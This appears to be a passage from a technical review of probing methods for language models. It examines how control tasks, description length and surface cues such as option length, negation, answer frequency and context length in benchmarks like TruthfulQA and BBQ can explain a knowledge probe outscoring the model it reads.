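A high score on such a control shows that the probe can use the subject or the option text, but not that doing so would help it predict the real answer key. To test that, researchers can shuffle the real labels among items that share the feature. Shuffling within subjects, for example, keeps each subject's real proportions of As, Bs, Cs and Ds, but the labels no longer match the individual questions. Any score above chance must then come from these proportions.

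Mehrafarin and Konstas used both kinds of control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They recorded activations at each token while a model wrote out its reasoning, then inserted each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the activation "recovering". They trained a linear probe to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks, keeping all activations from a question on the same side of the train-test split.

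Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating an activation's position. In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all activations at the same position a single random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The table gives the average AUC over the 25 tasks.

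| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Selectivity | Qwen 2.5 7B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | – | 0.796 | – |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The score of 0.615 is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probe can identify positions to some extent and remember arbitrary labels for them. But it gains little from the real success rates, which for Llama account for about 0.05 of its 0.34 lead over guessing. Selectivity against shuffled labels was positive for every task and both models. It was smallest, at 0.042, for Qwen on a causal-judgement task, where the probe itself barely beat guessing.

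However, shuffling within positions also mixes labels from different questions. Some questions yield many recovering activations and others few or none. A probe could beat this control by giving high scores to all activations from the questions that yield many, without distinguishing between activations from the same question. Computing the AUC separately for each question would remove this advantage.

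*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied models that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control kept the pattern of positions in another way, by giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. Across three tasks, the control probes scored about 50, 24 and 18 percent, which is what position alone predicts. The real probes scored between 93.8 and 100 percent, so position cannot explain their success.

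### Controls depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe can learn. If so, the control score should be the same whatever activations the probe receives. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. It compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a series of vectors to place before the text and has the model itself predict the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

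| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

All three methods did much worse on random tags when the model's weights were random. This is probably because a probe has to identify a word before it can assign the word's tag, and words are easier to identify from a trained model's activations.

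Hewitt and Liang's results also vary with the model, but in the opposite direction. Their linear probe scored 75.7 percent on random tags when applied to a version of ELMo with untrained layers, compared with 71.2 percent on the trained first layer. They had kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left only the layers above them untrained, so words were still easy to recognise, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. Differences in selectivity between layers or models therefore partly reflect how easy the words are to recognise. Comparing different probes on the same activations avoids this problem.

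Li and colleagues argue that a random model is the better test of what a method learns by itself. The two tests give different results for prompting. It is the least selective method in the table, but with a random model it scores barely above the 12.6 percent achieved by always naming the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns much less by itself than the probes do. But prompting works through the model's layers, and no prompt may work when those layers are random. They also suggest that noise in the random model hinders learning. The prompt could therefore still learn a good deal by itself when the model is trained.

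For multiple-choice questions, the corresponding baseline is a knowledge probe trained on activations from a random copy of the model. If that probe beats the best constant answer, the text and the probe can produce some of the accuracy without anything the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained model with 100 random copies, which allows a significance test of the trained model's lead. Some of its experiments randomize only the layers and keep the trained word vectors. This baseline is harder to beat because the probe can still use whatever the word vectors contain.

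On factual questions, a probe on a trained model will often easily beat the random-model baseline, because a random model contains no facts. Its lead could be equally large whether the trained model worked out the answer or only retrieved relevant facts that the probe then combined.

### How many bits the labels take

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort, and description length takes this into account. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov have a sender transmit the labels in blocks to a receiver who has only the activations. With $K$ options, each label in the opening block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 bits for four options. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2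 p$ bits. They retrain after every block until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. For the 2,208 TruthfulQA training items, guessing costs 4,416 bits. Once a probe gives the correct option a probability of 0.8, each further label costs only 0.32 bits. A probe that learns from a few examples therefore produces a much shorter code than one that needs most of the data.

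Voita and Titov tested this measure on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), which gives a negative selectivity. This can happen because a word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. On the first layer with context, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. The code for the random tags was longer in all ten probe settings on the word vectors, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

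The measure also separates trained from random models more clearly than accuracy does. In a second tagging experiment, the probe scored 97.8 percent on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 percent when the layers were random, but the code was 192 kilobits long for the trained model and 294 for the random one. Voita and Titov also used another code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two codes usually agreed. They disagreed on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the block-by-block code was shorter for the trained model, at 55 kilobits against 65, but the other code was slightly shorter for the random one.

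Measuring description length doesn't fix a control that gives each question its own random letter. Every new block consists of new questions, so the probe can't get below 2 bits per label on average. Researchers can instead compare the code length for the real answer key between layers, or between a trained model and a random one. A long code suggests that the probe reached its accuracy by learning many separate cases, while a short code means that the probe quickly learned a rule connecting the activations to the key. The model may not have applied that rule itself, and the rule may have little to do with the question. For example, if correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a probe can learn this from a few examples, which also produces a short code.

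## Length, negation and other surface cues in the answer options

Correct options often differ from wrong ones in ways that have little to do with the question. A test writer may add words and qualifications to make the correct option strictly accurate, then write the wrong options with less care. On some subjects, the right answer may usually be "no". A probe can raise its score by learning these surface cues.

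### From the test writer to the probe

Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, documented how such cues arise. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the 505 four-option questions from textbooks and course material. In the first version, the correct option was the single longest one in more than 55 percent of questions, while chance would give 25 percent. The word "always" occurred 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" occurred 13 times, only in correct ones. The instructions to GPT-5.2 later required options of similar length, but the correct option was the longest in two of the three example questions.

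Ermilov then lengthened 136 wrong options, which brought the share of questions where the correct option is the longest down to 43.2 percent. He also replaced "always" with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily", but these words also occur only in wrong options.

A cue like this can reach a probe in three steps:

1. The writer gives correct options some property more often than wrong ones.
2. The model reads the options, so its activations carry traces of their length and wording.
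3. Training on the answer key strengthens any weights that help to predict the correct option, including weights that respond to the property.

The probe can then use the cue on unseen questions, because the same people wrote them. Keeping training and test questions separate therefore does not prevent this.

Ermilov argues that the remaining cues should hardly affect comparisons between models, since all models are tested on the same questions. This argument does not extend to comparing a model with a probe, because only the probe has trained on the benchmark's answer key and could have learned the habits of the benchmark's writers from it.

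In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only the ten answer options for each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. The model chose correctly 23 percent of the time. After they fine-tuned it on other items from the benchmark, again without the questions, it chose correctly 41 percent of the time. A classifier like this one, which sees only part of each item, is called a partial-input baseline.

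### The cues in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, where Park and colleagues found gains of about 20 points, has long had such problems. In the original multiple-choice version, several of a question's wrong options often say nearly the same thing. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that this gives the answer away. Turner's decision tree discards any option that implies another, since only one can be correct, and looks for the odd one out. If three options predict different misfortunes from breaking a mirror and the fourth says that nothing will happen, the fourth is probably correct.

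In theory, these rules can pick the correct answer to 79.6 percent of the questions from the answer options alone. That figure comes from Turner's own labels for 256 questions and may be slightly too high. When he had a language model apply the rules, accuracy was about two thirds, far above the 22 percent expected from guessing.

TruthfulQA responded with a version that has only two options per question. The false option was picked by hand and kept similar in format and length to the correct one where possible. Nearly all models did better on the new version, which TruthfulQA took as a sign that they had not been exploiting the extra options much. But guessing gives 50 percent with two options, so a model could do better on the new version even if the extra options had helped it on the old one. The models in this comparison also had not trained on the answer key, so their results are weak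 evidence of what a trained probe would do.

The new version still contains cues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each of its 1,580 answers by six numbers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- the rate of hedging words such as "may" or "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of words that are not repeats

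They trained a logistic classifier on these numbers to label single answers as true or false. The classifier was not given the questions, and both answers to a question stayed on the same side of the train-test split. Its accuracy was 68.9 percent, with an AUC of 0.715. They then retrained it without some of the features.

| Features | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.9 | 0.715 |
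| Without word count | 68.4 | 0.709 |
| Without hedging | 68.0 | 0.707 |
| Without opening negation | 68.9 | 0.714 |
| Without number of negations | 62.5 | 0.641 |
| Without either negation feature | 58.2 | 0.592 |

Most of the signal comes from negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Leaving out only the opening negation makes almost no difference, because the negation count already includes it. Length contributes little, probably because of the revision. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

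The most useful cue varies between benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the same six features gave an AUC of 0.973, because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length features and related measures of wording, the AUC fell to 0.544. A probe would learn to score short answers higher if trained on HaluEval, and long ones higher if trained on FormationEval.

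Chandak and colleagues found an even larger effect on the two-option TruthfulQA with a more capable model. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the options alone, picked the correct one 83 percent of the time.

### Classifiers that learn the cue from activations

These results show that the cues are in the text. Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on activations learn them. They ran TruthfulQA's true and false answers through nine language and text-embedding models, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell true from false. They then wrote 131 new test questions about popular misconceptions with the cues reversed, so that the true answers were short and affirmative, while the false ones were longer, opened with a negation and contained a hedge.

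A classifier that responded only to truth would do equally well whichever way the cues pointed. The classifier on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 63.4 percent of 131 ordinary pairs about neutral facts, but in only 26.7 percent of the new pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Four of the other eight classifiers also scored below 50 percent on the new pairs.

To reduce the cues in the training data, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pairs that most helped their six-feature classifier and restored any they could. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features had an AUC of only 0.528. After training on these pairs, the Llama classifier scored 45.0 percent on the reversed set, compared with 24.2 percent after training on random sets of 476 pairs. Some of the reversed false answers are awkwardly worded, but all the classifiers were tested on the same answers,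 so the wording alone can't explain the improvement. But the score is still below 50 percent, so the pruned data may contain related cues that the six features don't capture.

The experiment treated each answer separately. A knowledge probe for multiple-choice questions reads only one activation, at the end of the prompt, which makes it harder to identify the numbered option with the cue. The model would have to carry that information forward to the last token. This seems likely for a cue as conspicuous as an opening "no", but Namjoo and colleagues did not test it.

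### Whether cues could produce the probe's gain

Turner's rules appear to do about as well on TruthfulQA without the question as the knowledge probes do with it. However, the figures are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues sampled four options for each question, Turner used the original lists of options, and the other two studies used the two-option version.

A rough calculation can at least show whether cues of this size could matter with four options. Suppose a reader gives each option a score, the scores of wrong options follow a standard bell curve, and the correct option's scores follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. The chance that the correct option has the highest of $k$ scores is

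$$P_k(d) = \int \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ the share of it below $x$. An accuracy of 83 percent with two options corresponds to $d = 1.35$. Llama's own 56.7 percent with four options corresponds to $d = 1.05$. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the best combination of them has

$$d = \sqrt{1.05^2 + 1.35^2} = 1.71$$

which gives 76 percent accuracy with four options. The table repeats the calculation for the five models in the main TruthfulQA comparison by Park and colleagues, and also for the weaker signal from the six features. All figures are percentages.

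| Model | Model alone | Estimate with six features | Estimate with options-only classifier | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7 | 54 | 69 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 65 | 76 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 65 | 76 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 67 | 77 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 77 | 83 | 85.8 |

The six simple features would account for less than half of each probe's gain. Adding everything that the options-only classifier picked up would bring the estimates to within about three points of the probes' scores. Any extra signal of the same strength would produce the same numbers, including a correct answer that the model encoded but did not output, so this doesn't show that the probes use the cues. The estimates may also overstate what the cues add, because they treat the cues as independent of the model's own answers, and the model reads the options too and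 may already use some of the same evidence. But the cues are evidently strong enough to be a serious explanation for a gain of 20 points.

Chételat and colleagues' added network also helped more on HellaSwag than on MMLU, and the correct answer is easier to pick from the options alone on HellaSwag. The network reached about 87 percent there, five points more than the model alone. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier, built on a far smaller model, scored 87 percent on HellaSwag without the passage the options are meant to continue. On MMLU, the added network gained almost nothing, and the options-only classifier scored 39 percent, 14 points above chance.

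Park and colleagues' main experiments compare the knowledge probe with the model and with other steering methods, but not with a classifier that reads only the text. Two of their further checks come closest to addressing surface cues. In one, they tested their activation-editing method on TruthfulQA questions with newly sampled wrong answers. Over ten samples, the results had a standard deviation of only 1.3 to 2.5 points. But the new wrong answers come from the same pool as the old ones, so they probably have the same style.

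In the other check, they applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age and gained 5.7 points. BBQ-Age has different answer symbols and a different number of options, so the probes must respond to more than the symbols. But about half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer. A probe that had learned to prefer guarded or negative options would do well on those, so this check doesn't rule out the cues either.

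### When a negative answer is the right one

One defence of TruthfulQA is that negation is often part of the correct answer. The benchmark asks about superstitions, myths and misconceptions, and the true answer to many such questions is that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negative answers are often appropriate. On this view, a probe that favours denials may be responding to the model's recognition that the question repeats a popular error.

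The pruned benchmark keeps only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 10 of 26 about the paranormal, but 14 of 16 about misquotations. If a probe outperformed the model by less on the pruned set, the reason could be that the cue was gone or that there were fewer questions on which the model repeats popular errors. Researchers would have to compare the gains topic by topic to distinguish these explanations.

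But a probe can also favour denials without recognising any particular error, and it will do well as long as the benchmark contains few popular beliefs that are true. The reversed test set helps distinguish this from recognising errors, because it contains questions on similar topics whose true answers are affirmative. The Llama classifier's result of 26.7 percent suggests that it had mostly learned the form of the answers. A knowledge probe for multiple-choice questions would need its own test of this kind.

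### What an options-only score can include

Subtracting an options-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can give the model too little credit, because a capable language model may recognise a true statement without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a clear case of this in 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Length is a poor guide to the answers, since choosing the longest option is right only 27.8 percent of the time and choosing the one with the most words 30.1 percent. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3 percent from the options alone. On 11.8 percent of the questions it chose correctly in all eight of the option orders he tried, which would almost never happen by chance.

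One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option says "various" instead of "minor". The two options look nearly the same, but someone who knows the law can tell which phrase appears in it. A classifier that distinguishes them is using knowledge of the subject, even without seeing the question.

Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone doesn't solve the problem for other models. Ovcharov dropped every question that Haiku had guessed in at least five of the eight orders of the options. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the question, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent. GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, has a similar weakness. The cleaning reduced what models could guess when prompted with the options alone,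 but by fine-tuning, Chandak and colleagues reached 93 percent on GoldenSwag, compared with 87 percent on HellaSwag.

A partial-input baseline can also miss cues. Namjoo and colleagues caution that some patterns appear only when a classifier is given the whole item. For example, correct options might repeat more words from the question than wrong ones do, and a classifier given only the options could not detect this.

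### What activations add to a strong reader of the text

A better test gives a capable classifier all the text that the model has read, trains it on the same labels as the probe, and measures how much the prediction improves when the classifier also gets the activations. In the notation for usable information, with $T$ for the text, $h$ for the activations and $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of available predictors, the added value is

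$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to A \mid T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid T, h)$$

The activations add nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power, because the text already determines them. A weak reader makes the activations look more valuable than they are.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin compared activations with several such readers. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin's probe predicted whether the model's eventual answer would be correct, rather than which option was correct. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer.

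On the first set of questions, the readers had the following AUCs:

| What the classifier reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave to its own 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| The same text, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| The same text, with a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 |
| Activations | 0.758 |

The activations lead the token probabilities by 0.243 and the word-frequency classifier by 0.118, but they have no lead over DeBERTa, a language model built for classifying text. If Kirin had made only the first comparison, or had used only Qwen as the fine-tuned reader, the activations would have seemed to contain much more information than the text.

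However, the DeBERTa result depends on the labels. The language model often kept writing after it had answered, and Kirin had graded its last answer. When he graded its first answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe reached 0.777. The test set contained only 45 incorrect answers, so changing a few labels can change the scores a lot.

Equal scores also don't show that the activations add nothing, since two classifiers can be right about different cases. To measure what the activations add, researchers have to train a classifier on both sets of features, and Kirin found that combining them can easily go wrong. His earlier analyses compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of other features together, which left the other features with almost no weight, so the combined classifier scored the same as one that used only activations. In later analyses he compressed only the activations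 and added the other features afterwards.

The corrected method was used on a second set of 1,164 questions. Token probabilities and simple facts about each question, such as the length of the required proof, had an AUC of 0.681, and the activations had an AUC of 0.683. Adding the activations to the token probabilities and simple facts raised the AUC by 0.053, to 0.734. The 95 percent confidence interval for this increase runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

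Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74 percent of the time. The word-frequency classifier did so 75 percent of the time, so the probe's result may not reflect information about the model's reasoning. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the model would settle on the wrong answer sooner than on the right one, so both classifiers may have relied on signs in the text that the model was rushing.

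For TruthfulQA, the same test would fine-tune a text classifier on the questions and options used to train the knowledge probe, then check whether adding the activations improves its predictions. Results should be reported separately for questions that the model gets wrong, since the claim of unused knowledge is about those questions. If the activations improve the predictions on them, the cues that the text classifier has learned cannot explain the improvement, though the probe may still have computed part of the answer itself. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because a strong text classifier may predict the answers from its own factual knowledge, which would make the activations redundant even if the model had also computed the correct answer.

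## Answer frequency and the make-up of the answer key

A probe trained on an answer key can learn which answers tend to be correct in that dataset, a pattern the language model can't infer from a single question. If the model rarely gives an answer that is often correct, the probe can outscore the model partly by predicting that answer more often.

Three regularities can help a reader guess:

- **Position frequency.** The correct option stands in some positions, or behind some letters, more often than in others.
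- **Answer frequency.** The same answer, or several wordings of it, is correct in many of the dataset's questions.
- **Popularity.** Correct options are more common in ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, than wrong ones.

A model can absorb popularity from its training text, but it can learn the other two only from the dataset itself, for instance from a few solved examples in the prompt. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions and their options out of random words and picked the correct answers at random. Each prompt began with five solved examples. In four of the five runs per model, the correct answer was in the same position in every example and test question. Some models had median scores above 95 percent, and none of the 13 averaged below 40 percent. When the researchers replaced the option letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models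 fell to nearly 25 percent, which is chance. A knowledge probe trains on thousands of solved examples, so it could learn such patterns too.

### The answer key of BBQ

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the social-bias benchmark on which Llama's probe made its largest gain, consists of short scenes about two people who differ in age, religion or another social trait. In one scene, a book club meets its two organizers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and the question is who was forgetful. This context is ambiguous, so the correct option is "undetermined" or an equivalent phrase. A disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old can't remember some members' names. Every scene comes with both contexts and two opposite questions, so "undetermined" is correct exactly half the time.

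Park and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B chose "undetermined" in 13 to 27 percent of cases across BBQ-Age and BBQ-Religion, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. These ranges are enough to work out roughly where the probes did better. Let $u$ be the share of all questions on which a reader chooses "undetermined", $A$ its accuracy, and $a$ the share of all questions that are ambiguous and that it answers correctly. It can't get an ambiguous question right without choosing "undetermined", so $a$ is at most $u$. Its other $u-a$ choices of "undetermined" are errors on disambiguated questions, which leaves at most $\tfrac12-(u-a)$ correct answers there. Therefore

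$$\frac{A+u-\tfrac12}{2} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min\left(u,\tfrac12\right)$$

Accuracy also can't exceed $\tfrac12+u$, so Llama's 67.6 percent on BBQ-Religion can't be paired with 13 percent, and the probe's 89.1 percent on BBQ-Age can't be paired with 38 percent. This leaves only one possible pairing. The table assumes that half the test questions are ambiguous, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and reader | Chooses "undetermined" | Accuracy overall | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated |
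|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age, Llama | 13 | 59.9 | 23–26 | 94–97 |
| BBQ-Age, probe | 51 | 89.1 | 90–100 | 78–88 |
| BBQ-Religion, Llama | 27 | 67.6 | 45–54 | 81–91 |
| BBQ-Religion, probe | 38 | 78.1 | 66–76 | 80–90 |

On BBQ-Age, the probe did worse than Llama on the questions whose context contains the answer. Its entire 29-point gain came from choosing "undetermined" on ambiguous questions. On BBQ-Religion, it was also clearly better only on the ambiguous questions.

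A preference for "undetermined" would not be enough to produce these scores. A reader that always chose it would get 50 percent, less than Llama alone. But a reader that could tell the two kinds of context apart would do much better:

| Reader | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guesses among the three options | 33 |
| Always chooses "undetermined" | 50 |
| Tells the contexts apart and guesses between the two people | 75 |
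| Tells the contexts apart and otherwise keeps Llama's answer, BBQ-Religion | 91–95 |
| Tells the contexts apart and otherwise keeps Llama's answer, BBQ-Age | 97–98 |

Even the reader that only guesses between the two people scores within about three points of the probe on BBQ-Religion. A probe therefore needs only one extra piece of information to beat Llama by a wide margin: the type of context, which it learns to use by training on the answer key.

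### Context length as a cue

The type of context in BBQ is easy to recognise from its length. A disambiguated context is the ambiguous one with more text added, so it is always the longer of the two. In the nine examples that Parrish and colleagues print, one for each social category, the ambiguous contexts have 18 to 25 words and the disambiguated ones 42 to 61, so a single length cut-off would sort them all correctly. Other scenes in the dataset may be harder to sort this way, because their lengths could overlap.

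To stop human raters from using this pattern, Parrish and colleagues wrote 72 filler items, half of them short contexts with a definite answer and half long contexts without one. They left the fillers out of the final dataset, reasoning that existing models with no prior exposure to BBQ shouldn't be able to exploit the pattern. That reasoning doesn't apply to a probe trained on BBQ's answer key, because the training exposes it to BBQ.

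BBQ-Age also reuses scenes, filling about 25 templates with different words to produce 3,680 questions, or roughly 147 per template. Unless researchers keep all questions from a template on the same side of the train-test split, a probe can learn which recurring scenes end early.

However, the ambiguous questions test the ability to recognise that a context lacks the answer. Llama may represent the missing information and name a person anyway, as Park and colleagues suggest. Some of their results support this view, or at least are evidence against length as the whole explanation. On BBQ-Religion, both models' probes reach only about 80 percent, although a probe that sorted the contexts perfectly by length could reach more than 90 percent with Llama's answers. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered BBQ-Age questions without seeing any options, it was right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent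 when choosing an option and 92.5 percent for its probe. Qwen could evidently give many of the correct answers in another format. There is no such result for Llama, which has a much larger gap between its probe's accuracy and its own.

### Balancing the order of the options

Park and colleagues presented each question with its options in several orders, which removes position cues. Their BBQ datasets are exactly six times the size of the originals, which matches the six possible orders of three options. Across the six orders, "undetermined" appears in each position twice, so a probe that uses only position gets a third of the questions right.

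But "undetermined" is the correct answer in all six orders. Reordering changes where an answer stands and leaves its meaning alone:

$$P(\text{position } j \text{ is correct}) = \tfrac13 \qquad P(\text{“undetermined” is correct}) = \tfrac12$$

To use the second probability, the probe has to find the position of "undetermined" in each prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt probably contain this information, since the model needs it to output that option's symbol. BBQ uses ten phrases for this answer, such as "not known" and "cannot be determined", so a probe can't rely on a single string. It could still use the meaning they share or the negation that several of them contain.

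### Trained prompts that guess facts

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to measure how many facts a language model stores. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested BERT by having it fill the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Others then looked for better prompts by training on similar facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained a short series of vectors to place around the subject's name. On the LAMA benchmark, which covers 41 relations such as birthplace and native language, BERT's accuracy was 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts, 42.2 percent with the best earlier trained prompts and 48.6 percent with these vectors.

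Zhong and colleagues found that very simple classifiers could predict many of the test facts from the training facts alone, although no fact appeared in both sets. The extra correct answers had seemed to come from BERT, because knowing where Dante was born should not help predict where John Donne was born. But always choosing a relation's most common answer was right 17.3 percent of the time. French, for example, accounted for 60 percent of the native languages, and Antarctica for 72 percent of the continents. A classifier that also used the words in the subject's name reached 24.6 percent. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

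To find out whether trained prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on two altered copies of BERT. One had entirely random weights, and the other, which was easier to train prompts on, had only random word vectors. Neither copy could retrieve the original BERT's facts, but the trained prompts still produced some correct answers by giving the most common answer and by using words in the names.

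Zhong and colleagues then separated the test facts that the random controls could predict from those they could not. Their prompts beat earlier ones on both parts, so the gain came from both better guessing and better retrieval of facts. Training adjusts five vectors of 768 numbers each, or 3,840 numbers per relation, about a quarter as many as the linear probes on TruthfulQA have.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, changed the answer key instead. They built a new test set with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation was correct equally often. With the handwritten prompts, the accuracy of a larger BERT fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on the new set. This could be partly because the new set has more obscure answers. But BERT's predictions were still concentrated on a few answers. On average, the five most common correct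 answers covered 48 percent of a relation's questions in LAMA and 8 percent in the new set, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 58 percent in LAMA and 52 percent in the new set.

Some of the prompts that scored best on LAMA did not express the relation being tested. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "used to work in" scored 11.0 percent and "was born in" scored 40.3 percent. Cao and colleagues found that, even without a person's name, the second prompt led BERT to predict places in proportions much closer to those in LAMA's answer key than the first prompt did. The higher score is therefore little evidence that BERT had stored where these people worked. A probe's weights can similarly fit the proportions of answers in a benchmark.

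### Popular answers

Cao and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and did not train them on the answer key, so BERT's preference for certain answers must have come from its own training text. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) later causally linked such predictions to properties of the training data. If correct options are generally more popular than wrong ones, a preference for popular answers will raise a model's score.

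In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured how well popularity alone identifies the correct option. For each question, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages most similar to all the options combined, without using the question itself. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and treated the option with the most passages as the answer.

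| Question set | Options | Chance (%) | Original wrong options (%) | Wrong options by Qwen3-80b (%) | Wrong options by GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 3 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 42.0 | 33.2 |
| Biopsychology | 4 | 25.0 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 25.9 |
| Immunopharmacology | 4 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| SciQ (school science) | 4 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 19.4 |

How much popularity helps depends on which model wrote the wrong options. On SciQ, it helps a good deal against Qwen's wrong options but is misleading against GPT-OSS's. It also depends on the texts used to measure popularity, since correct options were not consistently more common in a collection larger and broader than Wikipedia. People's judgements of which terms are widely recognised did not match the Wikipedia measure either, and in some question sets they ran in the opposite direction.

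A preference for popular answers seems too weak to explain a gain of 20 points. By the bell-curve calculation used for surface cues, an independent cue that scores 34 percent alone would raise Llama's 56.7 percent on TruthfulQA by only one or two points. But a probe can also learn when to count popularity against an answer. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so its wrong options may often be the more familiar ones. A model that favours familiar statements would then choose badly, and a probe could do better by learning the opposite preference from the answer key.

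### Controls and their costs

Researchers can score each type of answer separately. Recent work on BBQ often does this. For example, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out that a model that always declined to answer would look unbiased on ambiguous questions. Separate scores reveal such a model, but they are less precise because each uses fewer questions. Park and colleagues' BBQ-Religion test set has 480 different questions, about 240 of each type, so an accuracy near 80 percent would typically vary by two to three points through chance alone. Separate scores also don't reveal a probe that sorts contexts by length, because it can do well on both types.

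Another control is to match correct and wrong options on frequency. If an answer is correct in $n$ questions with $k$ options each, it should appear as a wrong option in $n(k-1)$ others. Recognising it then gives no advantage:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer text}) = \frac{n}{n+n(k-1)} = \frac1k$$

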